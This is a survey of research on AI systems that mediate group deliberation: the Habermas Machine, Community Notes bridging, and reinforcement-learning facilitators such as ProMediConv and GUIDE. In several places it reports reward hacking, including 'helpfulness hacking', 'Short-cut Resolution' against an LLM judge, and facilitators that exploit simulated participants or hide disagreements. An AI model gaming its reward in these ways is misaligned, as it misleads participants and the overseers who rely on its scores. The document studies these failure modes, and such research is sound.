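Developers usually fine-tune a language model towards what a typical user prefers. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, instead studied groups whose members held different views on questions such as whether to tax sugary drinks or renationalise Britain's railways. Participants wrote their opinions, a language model drafted statements for the whole group, and participants rated the drafts. The researchers then trained a reward model to use a person's written opinion to predict how much they would agree with a draft, so the same draft could score well for one member and badly for another.

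The system wrote 16 drafts. To pick one, it had to combine the group members' predicted scores for each draft into a single number. Economists call such a rule a *social welfare function*. A utilitarian rule takes the average, while a Rawlsian rule, named after the philosopher John Rawls, uses only the score of the least satisfied member. Suppose three people's predicted agreement with one draft is 9, 9 and 3 out of 10, and with another it is 6, 6 and 6. The utilitarian rule picks the first draft (an average of 7 against 6) and the Rawlsian rule picks the second (a minimum of 6 against 3).

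The choice of function made no measurable difference. One likely reason is that all the drafts came from the same model, and a draft that pleased the group on average rarely angered anyone. The choice could still matter for a more divided group or for more varied drafts.

People preferred the chosen statements more than 70% of the time over those of a model that only followed a prompt, and more than 65% of the time over the best opinion written by a human. In another test, researchers left some members' opinions out of the input without saying so, and those members were more likely to dissent from the result. This suggests that the model used what individuals wrote and did not just produce text that nobody could object to.

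### How the Habermas Machine works

The same group at DeepMind developed this system into the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. A group of about five people works through each question as follows:

1. Each participant spends five minutes privately writing an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A drafting model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
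3. A reward model reads one participant's opinion alongside the candidates and predicts how that person would rank them. It does this for every participant.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce a shortlist.
5. Participants rate and rank the shortlist, and the same voting rule picks a winner from their real votes.
6. Each participant privately writes a critique of the winner. The system drafts and selects again with the critiques added, and participants vote on the revised statements.
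7. Participants choose between the winning statements from before and after the critiques.

The whole round takes about 15 minutes, and participants never talk to each other. Professional mediators call this *caucus mediation*, where the mediator meets each side alone and then proposes something all sides might accept.

The reward model is a small language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, *r*, for each pairing of a person and a statement. The researchers trained it on real rankings, which they broke down into pairs, using a standard formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

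P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If a person's score for A is one point higher than for B, the predicted chance that they prefer A is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the rankings people gave. Only the gap between a person's scores affects the prediction, so adding ten points to all of them would leave it unchanged. There is therefore little basis for comparing one person's scores with another's, as the 2022 system did when it averaged them.

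The Habermas Machine therefore uses only the order of each person's scores. In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues give a further reason for this change: when a system adds up the strength of people's preferences, a participant may gain influence by exaggerating.

### A small election

Suppose Amir, Beth and Carl are discussing whether to lower the voting age to 16. The drafting model has written three statements, and the reward model has given them the scores below, which are invented for this example. Each person's predicted ranking is in brackets.

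| Statement | Amir | Beth | Carl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower it for every election | 4.0 (1st) | 0.2 (3rd) | 0.9 (3rd) | 1.7 |
| Try it in local elections first | 1.5 (2nd) | 0.8 (2nd) | 1.6 (1st) | 1.3 |
| Young people deserve more of a say | 0.7 (3rd) | 1.4 (1st) | 1.2 (2nd) | 1.1 |

Counting first choices gives a three-way tie. Averaging the scores picks the change for every election, because Amir's 4.0 outweighs the other two members' doubts. The Habermas Machine uses the *Schulze method*, which compares the statements two at a time. The local trial beats the change for every election 2–1, because Beth and Carl both rank it higher. It also beats the vague third statement 2–1, because Amir and Carl both rank it higher. The local trial wins overall because a statement that beats every other one is the winner under this method.

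Sometimes no statement beats all the others, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The Schulze method then uses chains of victories, rating each chain by its narrowest win. A statement wins if its strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back. With only three voters, all the wins in such a circle are 2–1, so the result is a tie. The method also prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which matters when one model writes all 16 candidates and some differ by only a few words.

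One wrong prediction can change the outcome. If the reward model predicts Carl's first and second choices in the wrong order, the vague statement beats each of the others 2–1. Tessler and colleagues see this as a question of fairness, since language models may predict less accurately for people who don't naturally write in standard English. They suggest showing participants the predictions made about them and letting them correct mistakes.

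### Where optimisation enters

People's judgements shape the output through fine-tuning on statements they rated highly and through selection of drafts by predicted votes. The fine-tuning statements came from 578 groups, with 2,473 members in total, who discussed 1,630 questions, so every later group receives drafts in a style those people liked.

The researchers did not use reinforcement learning to train the drafting model against the reward model, so the drafting model could not learn by trial and error to exploit the reward model's mistakes. A faulty reward model could pick the wrong draft for the shortlist, but the group could still rank that draft below the others.

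The researchers compared versions of the system with and without the fine-tuning and the simulated election. According to the 2026 essay, the election contributed most to the high endorsement. Much of the system's success therefore came from predicting which draft people would like. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model trained on people's rankings predicted this better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model that the researchers prompted without further training. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, so the comparison may not hold for current models.

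### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. The mediators received training in writing group statements and a generous bonus for each one that the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The lead over these amateurs was modest, and the comparison covered only first drafts, without critiques. The machine wrote its statements in seconds, while the humans took several minutes.

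The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, and longer statements tended to get better ratings. Participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 people found them clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. The panel's ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

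In three groups of participants, people preferred the statement revised using their critiques to the first one between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have preferred it just because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but some of the revised statements ignored them. People ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

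Participants' own positions on the issues also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side, so a four-to-one split scores 60 and a unanimous group scores 100. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves the score by 40 points, so the average gain is equivalent to one net change of side in every five discussions. In the first of the three main experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

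A comparison group of 372 people read and rated each other's opinions but saw no group statements, and their agreement did not change. Reading other people's views therefore cannot by itself explain the effect. When groups preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's, they converged to a similar degree, which suggests that the process may matter more than whether a machine or a person writes the statement.

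Participants may have converged because they found the reasons in the statement persuasive, or because they moved towards what looked like the group's view. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the comparison group never saw a single text presented as the group's opinion. A survey like the one used for the DRI could help by showing whether people's preferences had become more consistent with their reasons.

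Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. It met for three weekly one-hour sessions, without expert witnesses. Levels of endorsement and convergence were similar to those in the main experiments. On some questions, opinion moved the same way across groups. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused these shifts. The assembly and the three main experiments are useful replications, but the team that built the system ran them all. The training and evaluation data are public, so others can check the analysis and build their own versions.

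### What happened to minority views

A mediator trained on endorsement could do well by pleasing the majority and ignoring everyone else. To test for this, Tessler and colleagues used a model that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. For each question, they drew a line from the numbers for "no, I disagree" to those for "yes, I agree" and located every opinion and group statement along it. They then estimated how much the majority's and minority's opinions each affected where the group statement fell.

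On average, people in the minority made up 29% of a group. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, matching their share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised ones. The researchers attribute the increase to the revision process, in which the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the minority. This is encouraging because the system had no explicit instruction to protect minorities. However, the measure covers only how far a text leans towards yes or no, so a statement midway between the two could still leave out the minority's main reason.

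Giving the minority more weight in the text did not bring more people to its side. The side that started with a majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%, and overall people moved towards the majority's view. A group can therefore hear the minority, mention its view in the statement and still move away from that view. This is not in itself evidence of unfairness, since the majority may have had better arguments. Some other systems instead choose several statements under rules that guarantee minorities a share of them.

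### Is endorsing a text a form of deliberation?

Several political theorists argue that the Habermas Machine doesn't support deliberation at all. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, points out that participants act only four times, twice to write and twice to evaluate, and always alone. In the voting-age example, Beth might write that 16-year-olds will vote as their teachers tell them to. The system could include her worry in the group statement, and Amir could object to it in his critique, but neither would have to answer the other.

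Palomo Hernández also argues that the system tries to satisfy people's preferences, when deliberation should help them work out what those preferences ought to be. The evidence only partly supports this criticism. The reward model predicts agreement from a participant's existing opinion, and its training does not reward reflection. But people said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of discussions, so preferences do sometimes change during the process. The experiments cannot show how much of that change came from reflection.

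Tessler and colleagues named the system after Habermas because he proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Palomo Hernández objects that Habermas wanted people to be open to agreement, not to treat it as the required result, and that in 2022 he called consensus "unattainable". Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, also questions what kind of agreement a machine for generating consensus can produce. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, present the system as an example of treating a political problem as a technical one.

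Palomo Hernández goes further and says that the design rules out ending without agreement. The system always returns a statement, because some candidate always wins the vote. But winning means only that participants preferred that statement to the alternatives, and they can still say they disagree with it. An organiser who treated the winning statement as the group's agreed position would misread the result.

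Tessler and colleagues, who developed the system, accept some of these criticisms in their 2026 essay. They write that the design put fair aggregation of opinions ahead of judging their substance. The system does not check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. They also accept that private mediation loses some of the trust and empathy that people build face to face. In return, participants may speak more honestly, and in surveys they almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

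Their main reply is that "common ground" doesn't have to mean agreement about what to do. It can be a set of points that people accept for the sake of the conversation, or a statement of what the group agrees and disagrees on, which can then guide a vote or a negotiation. They regard the statements as proposals that people can criticise and reject, not as decisions.

This reply works if an organiser uses the Habermas Machine as one step in a longer process. A well-drafted summary of people's views could save an assembly hours, and the experiments give good evidence that the system can write one. They give much weaker evidence that it improves deliberation, because participants never had to defend a view to someone who rejected it. The reward also doesn't specifically favour clear accounts of disagreement, so a statement that sets out a conflict honestly will be chosen only if the reward model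 predicts that people will prefer it to one that plays the conflict down.

Larger groups could make this problem worse. Tessler and colleagues warn that optimising for endorsement among thousands of people might produce short, bland statements with little substance. They suggest working in stages. For example, 1,000 residents would form 100 tables of ten, and the system would look for common ground at each table, then combine the results ten tables at a time. People could inspect the statements at every stage. They also note that participants might misstate their opinions to sway the result, with effects that would be hard to predict.

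### Rewarding approval from people who usually disagree

Community Notes, a programme that X launched in 2021, lets users add context to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. It publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, an approach known as *bridging*. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes using these ratings to train language models to write notes, a method called *reinforcement learning from community feedback*.

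The programme's algorithm predicts the rating that user *u* will give to note *n* with this formula:

r_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generously this user rates. The product f_u · f_n is how well the note fits the user's viewpoint. The remaining term, i_n, is the part of the note's appeal that neither generosity nor viewpoint explains, and the algorithm uses it as the note's helpfulness score.

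Suppose that μ is 0.4, all users are equally generous (i_u = 0), and f_u is +1 for users on one side of politics and −1 for those on the other. A partisan note has an i_n of 0.1 and an f_n of 0.4, so the predicted ratings are 0.9 from the first side and 0.1 from the second. A more even-handed note has an i_n of 0.3 and an f_n of 0.05, so its predicted ratings are 0.75 and 0.65. If 80% of the raters are on the first side, the partisan note has the higher average rating, 0.74 against 0.73. But the even-handed note has the higher helpfulness score (i_n), 0.3 against 0.1.

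Under the proposal, a reward model would predict how different types of user would rate a draft note. The system would calculate the draft's expected i_n from these predictions and use it as the reward. People would still rate every note, and only their ratings would determine which notes are published.

Compared with the Habermas Machine, this would put much more pressure on the reward model, because reinforcement learning would train the writer directly against it. Li and colleagues describe a research plan, not a trained system, and they expect it to go wrong in several ways:

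- A model could learn to write persuasive, neutral-sounding notes that are inaccurate, which they call "helpfulness hacking". Stronger models could also assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim.
- Notes could converge on a single bland style designed to offend nobody. Li and colleagues say that simply maximising the predicted score would lead directly to this.
- Models could produce more notes than people have time to rate carefully, and human writers might lose interest and leave.

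Bridging gives some protection against notes that flatter one side, but much less against mistakes that both sides find plausible, because the score measures approval, not accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest also rewarding notes for being new in style or approach, to counter blandness. They also suggest having one AI attack a note while another defends it, to help raters spot errors. Rewarding novelty has its own risk, since a model could learn to vary its wording without finding anything new to say.

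The same reward would be hard to use for an AI facilitator in a small group. The algorithm learns from a long history of ratings which people usually disagree, and five strangers in a chat have no such history. A developer could ask them about their views beforehand and reward the facilitator when people on opposite sides approve of what it does. The reward would still measure approval, so a facilitator could raise it by avoiding questions that make either side uncomfortable.

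### Later designs

Some newer work tries to make predicted endorsement only one part of the score. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes choosing the statement with the highest total of:

α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Coverage measures how closely the statement matches each cluster of similar opinions. Diversity does the same for minority clusters, giving more weight to those that participants flag as important. Erasure is a penalty for leaving out important critiques. If the closest clause in a statement has a similarity of 0.3 to a critique, that critique adds 0.7 times its importance to the penalty. Facilitators and participants' representatives would agree on a range for each of the four weights beforehand, and participants could challenge any clause that misrepresented them.

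This would make it harder for a bland statement to win and would make the trade-offs visible. But the design is untested, and similarity between texts is another proxy. For example, "Some members worry that 16-year-olds will vote as their teachers tell them" would closely match Beth's opinion, even if the next sentence dismissed that worry without giving a reason.

*Habermolt* (2026) proposes instead that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. It argues that AI mediators save work for the organiser but not for the participants, who must still read, write and return as the discussion develops. Delegation could let far more people be represented, but it would strengthen the critics' objection, since people would exchange even fewer reasons with each other. It could also remove a safeguard in the Habermas Machine, where participants' real votes can correct a reward model that misjudged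 them. If representatives voted for them, a wrong prediction could decide the outcome unless someone checked it.

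## Reinforcement learning for facilitators in simulated conversations

The Habermas Machine learned from people's rankings of its drafts, but the value of a facilitator's question depends on how the discussion goes afterwards. Reinforcement learning suits this kind of problem because it can learn from rewards that arrive many turns later.

Reinforcement learning needs many conversations. With human groups of three talking for ten minutes, 1,000 training conversations would take 500 hours of participants' time, and the early groups would have a barely trained facilitator. *ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to mediate legal disputes over 1,000 simulated conversations, using about 16 hours of processor time. A developer can also rewind a simulated discussion to, say, the tenth message and have the facilitator stay silent instead of asking a question. Korre and colleagues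 recommend developing facilitation strategies on discussions between language models before paying for trials with people, partly because few datasets of human facilitation exist.

### Facilitation as a decision problem

Researchers usually describe the task as a *Markov decision process*, which has five parts:

- The state, s_t, is what the facilitator has to go on at turn t. This is mainly the transcript so far, perhaps with the time remaining.
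- The action, a_t, is what the facilitator does next, such as staying silent, asking a question, summarising or inviting someone to speak.
- The transition, P(s_t+1 | s_t, a_t), is the probability of each way the discussion might continue after that action.
- The reward, r_t, is a number that arrives after every turn or only at the end.
- The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

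A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return from turn t is:

G_t = r_t + γ r_t+1 + γ² r_t+2 + …

The transcript shows only part of the conversation's state. Someone who has typed nothing for three minutes may be content or furious, so a facilitator has to act on a guess about what people are thinking.

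The transition is how the group responds, including who replies, what they say, and whether they change their minds. Nobody can write it as a formula, so the system learns about it from sample conversations. When a developer replaces people with language models, the actions and the reward can stay the same, but the transition changes. The best policy for the simulated group may then work poorly with people.

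### Crediting one remark for a later outcome

Suppose a facilitator invites a silent member to speak at turn 3, and she mentions a fact that changes the discussion. At turn 9 the facilitator posts a clumsy summary that everyone ignores. The group reaches a good decision at turn 12, and the facilitator receives a single reward of 1. The simplest algorithm, REINFORCE, makes each action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it, so both the invitation and the summary become more likely. Wei and colleagues used this algorithm with a discount factor γ of 0.999. Over their limit of 20 turns, this gives the first remark about 98% as much credit as the last.

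Training on enough conversations tends to correct this mistake, because clumsy summaries also turn up in discussions that fail. This is one reason the method needs so many conversations.

Comparing several attempts at the same conversation reduces the noise. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), which trains the negotiators rather than a facilitator, runs several negotiations from the same starting point and has an LLM judge score each final text from 0 to 5. If four attempts score 4, 2, 2 and 0, the average is 2, so training makes the first dialogue more likely and the last less likely. Training still rewards or penalises the whole dialogue, including any irrelevant remarks. A negotiation that ends without agreement scores 0, so an honest deadlock can never score higher than even the worst agreement.

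Training can assign credit more finely when a program can check the content of a message. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* attaches separate rewards to the parts of a message that share information and the parts that request it. This works because the task has facts to check. A facilitator's most useful message may be a question like "What do the rest of you think?", which contains nothing a program could verify.

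Another option is to reward timing at every turn. *When2Speak* (2026) trains models to decide when to speak, with different penalties for interrupting needlessly and for missing a moment when help was needed. To apply these penalties, someone must first decide when help was needed. According to *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), benchmarks of this kind typically mark a single correct point to intervene, often in synthetic conversations. That study instead tests timing against participants' own judgements.

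### Rewarding agreement

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Facilitation Agent for Consensus Building* (Ding and Ito, 2024) splits the facilitator into a controller, trained by reinforcement learning, that decides when to step in and what kind of move to make, and a language model that writes the message. The controller's state is a list of scores for how far each participant agrees. It can do nothing, send a facilitating message, or ask for more opinions. It receives a large reward when the group's combined agreement passes a threshold, and a smaller one for each turn the discussion continues below that threshold.

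This division makes learning much easier, because the controller has to compare only three options rather than every sentence it could write. But the controller can't distinguish between two groups with the same agreement scores, even if one has just heard a persuasive argument and the other has stopped caring.

A reward for every unfinished turn also has to be set carefully. If each turn earns 1 point and γ is 0.95, a discussion that never ended would be worth 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20 points. The bonus for agreement must be larger than that, or the controller does best by keeping people talking forever. Ding and Ito trained their controller on 500 discussions generated by a language model, and it reached agreement quickly on every topic they tried, so it evidently didn't learn to prolong discussions. But a large enough bonus gives the controller an incentive to reach the threshold as soon as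 possible, whether or not anyone has raised the main objection.

### Motivational interviewing with simulated participants

Motivational interviewing has a more detailed idea of success. It is a counselling method that helps people voice their own reasons for changing a habit, such as smoking. Counsellors listen for *change talk* ("I'd like to keep up with my kids") and *sustain talk* ("It's the only break I get"). In good practice, the person voices more change talk and less sustain talk, and the counsellor asks fewer questions and offers more *reflections*, which restate what the person has said.

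Galland, Pelachaud and Pecune (2025), in *Tailored Conversations beyond LLMs*, built a reinforcement-learning system for one-to-one interviews of this kind. Abulimiti, Maraev and colleagues (2026), in *A Reinforcement Learning-Based Facilitator for Simulated Group Motivational Interviewing*, extend the idea to a facilitator with two simulated participants. Their system works in four steps:

1. It observes the participants' recent *dialogue acts* (the type of each remark, such as a question or a reflection), numerical representations of their sentences, the progress of the session and its current stage.
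2. An LSTM, a neural network that carries a memory along a sequence, condenses this history. A policy trained with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that also rewards keeping some variety in the choice of actions, then picks the facilitator's next dialogue act.
3. A language model turns the chosen act into a natural sentence.
4. A reward module evaluates the outcome and sends the result back to the policy.

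The conference poster on the work does not give the reward's formula. For each of four language models, it compares the trained facilitator with the plain model. The figures below are average counts before and after reinforcement learning, and † marks a statistically significant change.

| Kind of remark | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Mistral Nemo 12B | Qwen 3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitator's reflections | 0.12 → 3.47† | 0.05 → 0.67† | 4.07 → 5.12† | 3.30 → 4.23† |
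| Facilitator's questions | 3.82 → 4.87† | 0.65 → 5.05† | 5.38 → 2.75† | 4.90 → 5.68 |
| Participants' change talk | 0.83 → 0.63 | 10.38 → 16.23† | 4.37 → 4.90 | 3.93 → 5.90† |
| Participants' sustain talk | 1.83 → 2.25 | 0.80 → 1.13 | 1.87 → 2.02 | 6.67 → 6.23 |

After training, reflections rose with all four models, and the facilitator moved from generic invitations towards planning, solutions, encouragement and requests for information. Sessions reached the later stages more often, with both receptive and resistant participants. Questions also rose with three of the four models, although good practice is to ask fewer.

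The effect on the participants was less consistent. Change talk rose significantly with two models and fell slightly with Llama. Sustain talk rose with every model except Qwen, though none of these changes was statistically significant. Change talk's share of the combined total is more informative than either count, because a busier conversation can produce more of both. That share clearly improved only with Qwen, rising from 37% before training to 49% after. It moved by less than one percentage point with the two Mistral models and fell from 31% to 22% with Llama.

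The choice of language model made more difference than the training. Before any reinforcement learning, the average count of change talk ranged from 0.83 with Llama to 10.38 with Mistral 7B, while training changed the count by about six at most. Abulimiti and colleagues conclude that the learned policy is strategically different and not merely more fluent. The results support this, but a different strategy is not necessarily more helpful.

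### Training against an LLM judge

Of this work, the system by Wei and colleagues comes closest to a facilitator trained on judged quality. It mediates legal disputes, but its job resembles a facilitator's because, unlike the Habermas Machine, it runs the conversation. They built it from 972 Chinese cases published in books on mediation, including quarrels between neighbours, unpaid wages and divorces. A small policy model chooses among 11 strategies, such as asking one side to take the other's perspective, and a language model writes the words.

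The policy first learned to imitate the mediators in the published cases. It then went through reinforcement learning, with language models playing the parties. After each turn, an LLM judge answered a multiple-choice question about whether the situation had worsened, stayed the same, improved or been explicitly resolved. The system converted the answers to numbers and averaged several of them to make the reward steadier.

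Wei and colleagues also tracked the Mean Attribute Difference (MAD), which was not part of the reward. A separate language model classified each party's behaviour into one of four ordered states, and MAD measured how far the parties moved between states, on average, from start to end.

| Measure | After imitation only | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes resolved | 77% | 91% |
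| Average number of turns | 11.6 | 10.3 |
| MAD | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The success rate rose by 18% in relative terms and MAD by only 2%. The judge that supplied the reward also decided whether a dispute counted as resolved, so the gain in success rate largely shows that training raised the score it was meant to raise. The parties' behaviour barely changed. A general-purpose model with no training on these cases reached a MAD of 1.09 when another model gave it feedback as it went.

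Wei and colleagues attribute the weak result on MAD to the reward, which contained no explicit signal about the parties' behaviour. They also describe "Short-cut Resolution", in which mediator models exploit the judge by ending a dispute in superficial agreement before dealing with everyone's claims. In a quarrel over a shared wall, for example, a model might get both neighbours to accept a repair date without settling who pays. MAD is another language model's judgement, not a direct observation of people, but it matched the verdicts of eight experienced human mediators fairly well, with a correlation of 0.74.

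No published study appears to have trained a facilitator with the DQI, or a similar index of deliberation, as its reward. Hadfi and Ito (2022) proposed a similar idea in *Augmented Democratic Deliberation* but did not test it. They suggested measuring deliberation by the loops through which related ideas pass back and forth between people in an online discussion, and having software agents add posts that would create more loops. An agent's own posts would become part of the discussion it was scoring, so it might score well just by repeating people's points back to them.

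Researchers have used the DQI to evaluate facilitators, which is a much weaker use of the score than training on it. According to *From DQI to C-DQI* (2026), one obstacle to training on it is the lack of a standard way to combine the DQI's categories.

### A test bed for facilitators in conflict

*ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) simulates negotiations to test facilitators rather than train them. It uses six exercises from Harvard Law School, on subjects such as the price of a new drug. Claude Sonnet 4 plays all the parties, each with its own ranking of the options. Depending on the run, the parties are accommodating, avoid contentious topics, compete, or have no assigned style.

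After every turn, GPT-4.1, acting as the judge, extracts each party's position on each topic and scores how much each pair agrees, from 0 to 1. The main measure is the average agreement over the last ten turns minus the average over the first ten. The study compared groups without a mediator, groups with a basic one that followed two simple prompts, and groups with a "socially intelligent" one that looked for misunderstandings, bad feeling, faulty reasoning and breakdowns in communication. The table gives the gain in agreement in percentage points, averaged over 30 conversations in each case.

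| Style of the parties | No mediator | Basic mediator | Socially intelligent mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No assigned style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The more sophisticated mediator helped competing parties most, but parties who avoided conflict did better with no mediator. The sophisticated mediator also spoke sooner and more often than the basic one, which may have disrupted groups that were settling the easy topics by themselves. A facilitator trained only on competing parties could learn to step in constantly and then harm a group that needed to be left alone.

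The judge also rated how well each intervention addressed the problems in the conversation. These ratings had almost no correlation (0.01) with whether agreement on the topic rose faster over the next five turns. Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues suggest that entrenched parties reject even good suggestions, and that a good intervention sometimes exposes a hidden disagreement, which lowers agreement for a while. If the second explanation is right, a reward based on agreement in the next few turns would train a facilitator to leave such disagreements hidden.

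Some researchers instead train models to slow conversations down. *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework* (2025) describes a model that steps in when collaborators hold contradictory beliefs and prompts them to re-examine the evidence, without taking a side. It would probably do badly under a reward for quick agreement.

Realistic simulation also loses some of its speed advantage. The participants in *ProMediate* do so much reasoning before they speak that one conversation takes one to three hours to run. Running a thousand of them one after another would take at least 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

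### How closely simulated participants resemble people

Simulated conversations can look human, but this does not establish that they are realistic enough for training facilitators. Three annotators rated 200 of the *ProMediate* conversations at 4.35 out of 5 for naturalness. Raters can tell whether "I suppose I could live with that" sounds like a person, but not whether a person would have said it at that moment to that facilitator. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) reports that its simulated disputes fit established sociological theories, but they may do so because the language models learned those theories from their training data.

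Flechtner found that groups of models begin with far less varied opinions than human groups, so a facilitator trained on them would get little practice with deep disagreement. Simulated participants can also be too peaceful. In the simulated online discussions of Tsirmpas and colleagues, one model could not produce toxic speech. A facilitator trained with such participants would never encounter insults, and it might earn a high reward for calm it had done nothing to bring about.

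Long conversations cause a different problem. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *CALM-IT* that language models in motivational interviews concentrate on the next reply and drift over a longer session. This matters for Abulimiti and colleagues' work because a person's resistance to change is supposed to carry over from one remark to the next. If that resistance fades by itself after 20 turns, the facilitator gets credit for a change it didn't cause.

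A facilitator's manner may also affect simulated participants differently from people. Okuhara and Ito (2025), in *Evaluating AI Dialogue with the Discourse Quality Index*, ran 60 discussions between copies of Claude 3.5 and varied the facilitator's personality. Less agreeable facilitators produced discussions with higher DQI scores, contrary to earlier findings on human deliberation. The evidence is weak, since each of the ten personalities was tested in only about six discussions and the differences in score among them were not significant overall. But a developer who trained on such discussions might end up with a brusque facilitator that people dislike.

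An older experiment shows how a policy adapts to its simulated users. *Discourse Coherence, Reference Grounding and Goal Oriented Dialogue* (2020) describes a system that had to work out which patch of colour a simulated user meant, and could ask a clarifying question before choosing. One version was trained with users who were less successful at identifying the colour on the first turn. Even when it was already at least 80% sure of the answer, it asked 67% more clarifying questions than a version trained with more successful users. Each version had adapted sensibly to its training users, but either could annoy or fail a different kind of user.

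The same thing could happen to a facilitator even with a good reward. Suppose the facilitator earns 1 point if every member of a group, asked privately afterwards, still supports the decision. Late in the charity discussion, it can either propose closing ("Shall we go with the eye-care charity?") or ask for doubts ("What would make you hesitate?"). The probabilities of earning the point are invented for this example.

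| Move | With simulated participants | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Propose closing | 90% | 50% |
| Ask for doubts | 80% | 70% |

The simulated participants agree with almost any proposal and still agree in private, whereas real people sometimes go along with a proposal and later regret it. Reinforcement learning would therefore teach the facilitator to propose closing the discussion, which earns an average reward of 0.9 in training. With real people, that move would earn only 0.5, while asking for doubts would earn 0.7. More training would reinforce the mistake, and the training results would not reveal it.

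Varying the simulated participants should help. Galland and colleagues use *meta-learning*, which trains a system to adapt quickly to different types of user. But variation is in some tension with stable training. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) deliberately keeps the simulated trading partner fixed, because a partner that is also learning makes the reward shift and can lead both sides into degenerate habits. The drawback is that the policy can exploit a fixed partner's quirks. Even if a developer writes many personalities, the same language model may be playing all of them, with the same underlying readiness to agree. The surest way to avoid this is to learn from human groups despite the expense, as Liu and colleagues did with their facilitator, GUIDE.

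## A facilitator that rewrites its own rules from feedback: the GUIDE study

GUIDE is the closest published example of the whole training loop running on human discussions. Liu and colleagues recorded groups of people talking with an AI facilitator, had language models write new rules based on the recordings, and tried those rules on new groups. The feedback came from participants' questionnaires and from an LLM judge that assessed one decision at a time.

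### Three tasks and 432 conversations

Each group of three stayed together for three discussions. One was the charity choice, which required unanimous agreement. Another was an open-ended policy discussion with no need to agree. The policy was either police use of live facial recognition or a rule that people must work, study or do community service to keep Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes.

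In the remaining task, three people negotiated over a bonus. All three could share $10, or two could make a deal and leave the third with nothing. A and B could share $9, A and C $7, and B and C $5. Everyone knew these figures. Shares had to be in whole dollars, and each member of the deal privately recorded the split afterwards. If their records differed, none of them got any money.

These tasks call for different kinds of help. A policy discussion may benefit from another objection, while a negotiation needs someone to check that the shares add up. Liu and colleagues had written a separate expert prompt for each of the three tasks and wanted to replace them with a single set of learned rules.

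The researchers first ran the expert prompts with 432 people in 144 groups. Each group had three conversations, for a total of 432. After each one, participants rated how safe, heard and comfortable they had felt and how much friction there had been, and wrote comments on what the facilitator had done well or badly. The researchers used 306 conversations for learning, 39 for checking the rules during learning and 87 for the final test. They kept each group's conversations in the same set, so the final test involved only groups that had played no part in the learning.

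### One round of learning

The learned rules formed a written playbook, which started empty. The models that wrote it never saw the expert prompts. The method adapts the one in *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which stores lessons as separate short items that a model can edit individually, because rewriting everything at once can destroy what the model has learned. In one of that paper's examples, a model condensed its notes from 18,282 tokens (pieces of words) to 122, and its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved with no notes.

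GUIDE went through 30 rounds of learning. Each round worked as follows:

1. A language model, the *reflector*, read ten conversations along with their outcomes and the participants' ratings and comments. If someone complained that the facilitator had interrupted, the reflector looked for the message responsible and drew a general lesson about when to wait.
2. A second reflector read the judge's verdicts from the previous round and looked for rules that had misfired, clashed or been missing. It could propose a lesson only if the same pattern appeared in at least two decisions.
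3. Another model, the *curator*, turned the lessons into edits. It could add, change, merge or delete rules, within a limit of 3,000 tokens for the whole playbook.
4. The facilitator model went back to particular moments in ten other recorded conversations and used the new playbook to decide whether to speak and what to say. It had to cite the rules behind each decision.
5. The LLM judge compared each decision with the one the previous playbook would have produced, without knowing which was which.
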